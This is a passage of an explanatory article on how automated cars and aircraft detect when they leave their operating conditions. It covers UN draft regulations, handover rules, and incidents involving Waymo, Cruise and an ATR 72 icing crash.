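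Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. The draft sets general performance requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no objective, quantitative ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A numerical tolerance for a visibility reading would not fit this approach.

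UN guidelines from 2024, written to inform the new rules, state that a system should recognise the boundaries of its ODD, refuse to activate outside them, anticipate foreseeable exits and begin a fallback when a condition no longer holds. It can do this only if it can tell whether the condition holds.

Two manufacturers could therefore both specify 200 m but use different guard bands, and each would have to defend its choice in its safety case. The right width depends on the sensor and the weather, which is a good reason not to prescribe one, but an approval authority then has no benchmark for judging a guard band. The rules could still help by requiring every manufacturer to state whether its limit refers to the true value or the reading, and how large the error between them can be.

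Regulation 185 requires tests near the boundary. According to the passages in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the safety case must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and which metrics and targets the manufacturer used to determine this. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict interpretation. A sensible test plan for our car would combine true visibilities above and below 200 m with sensor readings that are too high and too low. A plan that varied only the true visibility would miss the second column of the table above.

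### Guidance on a car outside its ODD

A guidance document on how to apply the two texts is still in draft, and WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer moving a service to a new area might not have to change its ODD if the area falls within the existing limits and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. Different traffic laws would require a change to the safety case. Considering local conditions also matters for measurement error, because in a foggier place our car would be near its 200 m limit more often and its monitor would make more mistakes.

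Another part defines "ADS operation outside its ODD" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences, so the definition affects what they report to authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise for the July 2026 meeting that replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The compromise also refers to a single feature instead of the whole system, which makes sense because one car can have several features with different ODDs.

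The new wording is more neutral, since thickening fog can put a car outside its ODD without any fault in the car. It still doesn't settle whether "conditions" means the true or the measured ones. In the earlier example, where the true value was 185 m and the reading was 205 m, the car failed to meet its conditions, but its records would show that it had met them. A manufacturer can report such a missed exit only if something else reveals it, such as a nearby weather station or a crash investigation. A company with a poor monitor could therefore report fewer exits than one with a good monitor, so authorities should be careful about treating a low count as a sign of safety.

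### When too little time remains for a handover

The UN texts distinguish features that rely on a person to take over, called ADSF-1, from those that don't, called ADSF-2. For an October 2026 meeting in Sydney, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a change to the rules for ADSF-1. If too little time remains for a safe handover, or the car has been unable to complete one, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition by itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the change is meant to avoid giving control to an unprepared person.

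GlobalAutoRegs also summarises several related proposals from the same group. Early notice of a handover would not start the procedure. The car would give up control gradually as the person took over, and could increase its control again if the vehicle's response became unsafe. If the person was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover, stop and explain why.

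A rule about "insufficient time" requires the car to determine how much time it has. Suppose the car measures visibility at 215 m, and visibility is falling by 2 m each second. The true visibility is between 185 and 245 m, so the car may have up to 22 s before visibility reaches the 200 m limit, or it may already have crossed it. If the car plans for the worst case, a 10 s handover requires a reading of at least 250 m, as calculated earlier, so it would have to stop without asking the driver to take over.

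That is safer than surprising someone who is reading, but it could cause many unnecessary stops, some of them in a live lane. The manufacturer can avoid most of them by having the system request a handover earlier when fog thickens gradually. The proposal would make the most difference in a sudden fog bank, where there may be no time to request a handover. None of this is binding yet. The drafting group begins its second phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

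### Ranges and distributions in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific advice on monitoring. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks developers to monitor whether a system's inputs are within the ODD, in both the range of each parameter and their distribution, and to notify users when they are not.

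A check on the distribution of inputs can catch problems that a range check misses. Suppose engineers trained a runway-finding network on approaches spread evenly from 4° left to 4° right of the centreline. If 100 successive images all come from between 3.5° and 4° to the right, each is within range, but together they don't match the training data, where only about 6% of examples may fall in that strip. The distribution check needs many inputs to detect this, so it responds more slowly than a range check.

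The concept paper leaves the developer to decide how accurate the measurements must be, so it sets no tolerance either. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways of meeting them.

### A closed freeway

In autumn 2026, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway. One tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The cars kept operating on city streets.

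As with the unannounced roadworks described at the start, the missing information was that somebody had closed the road. Highway patrol cars holding back traffic are strong evidence of a closure, but a system that treats them only as slow vehicles may try to pass them. The system would have to infer the closure from the patrol cars, so better cameras would not fix the problem.

California's freeway ban also shows how a regulator can deal with a condition that is hard to detect. A car can tell from its map that it is on a freeway much more reliably than it can tell whether workers have closed that freeway. The ban therefore set a limit that is easier to monitor, but it also excluded every open freeway. A narrower restriction would need a reliable source of closure information, such as live messages from the road operator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA has listed work zones as a possible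 chapter in its updated voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

The incident should be weighed against Waymo's overall safety record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers would have had. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large and was measured over a long distance. If the advantage also holds on freeways, banning the cars there could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

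The average can't show how the cars behave at closures, though. Closures make up a small share of all driving, so the cars could handle every one badly with almost no effect on the 82%. The comparison also leaves out harm that involves no injury, such as blocking a road.

### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

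Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that their choice was safe. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

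Asking for confirmation makes sense on an ordinary day. If one signal in 10,000 is dark and a camera wrongly reports a working signal as dark one time in 1,000, only about 9% of its reports of dark signals are correct, so a second opinion is valuable. If a power cut darkens 30% of signals, 99.8% of the same camera's reports are correct, and asking adds almost nothing. The cars lacked the information to distinguish these situations. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would revise the confirmation procedure, which dated from its early deployment.

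Remote support also has a capacity problem that tests of a single car won't reveal. If 1,000 cars each ask for help every two hours and each answer takes 30 s, ten workers can handle the 500 requests an hour, because together they can answer 1,200. If a power cut then makes every car ask once every 10 minutes, there will be 6,000 requests an hour, and most of the fleet will soon be waiting. A company that plans its staffing as if requests were independent will have too few workers when one event affects every car.

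ISO 23793-1, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, could make such a queue longer. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the standard requires human interaction with the system before a car that has reached a minimal risk condition resumes driving. This prevents a car with an undetected fault from setting off again by itself, but it also means that if a thousand cars stop, each one needs a separate human decision.

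UN working groups are considering both parts of the problem. A British paper from October 2026 raises the possibility of requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The European Commission has suggested that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists both among the papers for the Sydney meeting.

### The car that pulled over

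On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their 2024 report found that the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras. The car therefore moved to get out of the way of traffic, as its designers intended after a minor side collision.

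The unknown condition was whether the space around and beneath the car was clear, not a limit on weather, speed or road type. Pulling over is safe only if that space is clear, so the manoeuvre has its own operating conditions. The car has to check them just after a crash, when its sensors and model of the scene are least reliable. Using the earlier penalties of 5 for stopping in a busy lane and 1 for stopping at the roadside, and a penalty of 1,000 for dragging a person, the car should stay where it is if the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 0.4%. The chance is far higher than that after any collision with a pedestrian.

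California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after such a crash. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone would probably not have revealed such a rare problem, but an engineer who listed the assumptions behind pulling over might have found it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service at the end of 2024.

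The new UN rules only partly address this kind of failure. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that they don't define an unsafe place to stop. It also noted that if the car reaches a mitigated risk condition, the manufacturer doesn't have to report a stop in such a place or a conflict on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A crash with a serious injury would become known anyway, but a near miss with a person while pulling over might not. The drafting group has left until its next phase the question of how a stopping place can contribute to a collision.

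Canada has proposed requiring the system to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it, and gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space as examples. This would at least make stopping in the lane a legitimate choice, which the Cruise car needed.

### Ice that pilots cannot measure

Aircraft designers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because pilots usually can't measure the size of the water drops in a cloud. On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner was circling in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land in Chicago. It rolled out of control and crashed, killing all 68 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a ridge of ice had formed behind the rubber boots that inflate to break ice off the front of the wing. The ridge disturbed the airflow and made the ailerons, which control roll, move by themselves.

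The certification rules at the time covered clouds with typical drop diameters of up to 0.05 mm. Supercooled large drops, which are bigger than this and still liquid below freezing, were outside the tested conditions. They are too heavy to follow the air around the wing as small drops do, so they can hit it further back. They also freeze more slowly, so water can run back beyond the de-icing boots before freezing.

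The crew had no instrument that showed drop size. In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered operators of many similar aircraft to give pilots visual cues instead. These included ice on parts that don't normally collect it, ice on the wing behind the protected area, and ice further back than usual on the propeller spinner. For the ATR, ice on the cockpit side window was an important cue. Pilots who saw the cues had to leave the icing conditions.

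A cue of this kind is a visible effect of the hidden condition. Ice on the side window is good evidence of large drops, because large drops often put ice there and small drops rarely do. The link depends on the shape and speed of the aircraft, so a cue for one type may not work for another. The cue also takes time to appear, because some of the dangerous ice has to form before anyone can see it, and at night the crew needs enough light to see it.

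In 2014, the FAA added a rule on large drops for new designs of airliner that weigh less than 60,000 lb or have controls that the pilot moves without powered assistance. A manufacturer that wants approval for flight in icing has three options:

| Approved for large drops | What the aircraft must be able to do |
|---|---|
| None | Detect that it is in them, then fly safely while leaving all icing conditions |
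| Some | Detect that it has gone beyond the approved part, then fly safely while leaving all icing conditions |
| All | Fly safely in them |

The first option lets the manufacturer use visual cues instead of measuring drops, if it shows that the cues work. The manufacturer must also show that the aircraft can still fly with the ice it collects before the crew notices the cue, during two more minutes while they react and speak to air traffic control, and on the way out through a cloud 17.4 nautical miles across. Crossing that cloud at 180 knots takes nearly six minutes.

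Unlike the UN's road rules, the icing rule assumes that detection will be late and requires the aircraft to survive the delay. An equivalent rule for our car would require the manufacturer to show that the car is safe in visibility as low as 120 m, the true visibility when the car with the faulty reading stopped in the fog. If it isn't, the manufacturer would have to make the car request the handover earlier, use a better sensor or raise the limit. The regulator would not need to set a tolerance for sensor error, because a larger error would automatically make the test harder.

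Cars could use cues too. Marker posts on German roads normally stand 50 m apart, so the fifth post ahead is between 200 and 250 m away. If the camera detects it, posts are visible at 200 m or more, regardless of any offset in the fog sensor. But the posts carry reflectors, so at night they can mislead the car as tail lamps can. If the camera doesn't detect the fifth post, the cause may be fog, a bend or a lorry in the way. The manufacturer would have to test the cue against true visibility, as aircraft makers do with ice on a window.
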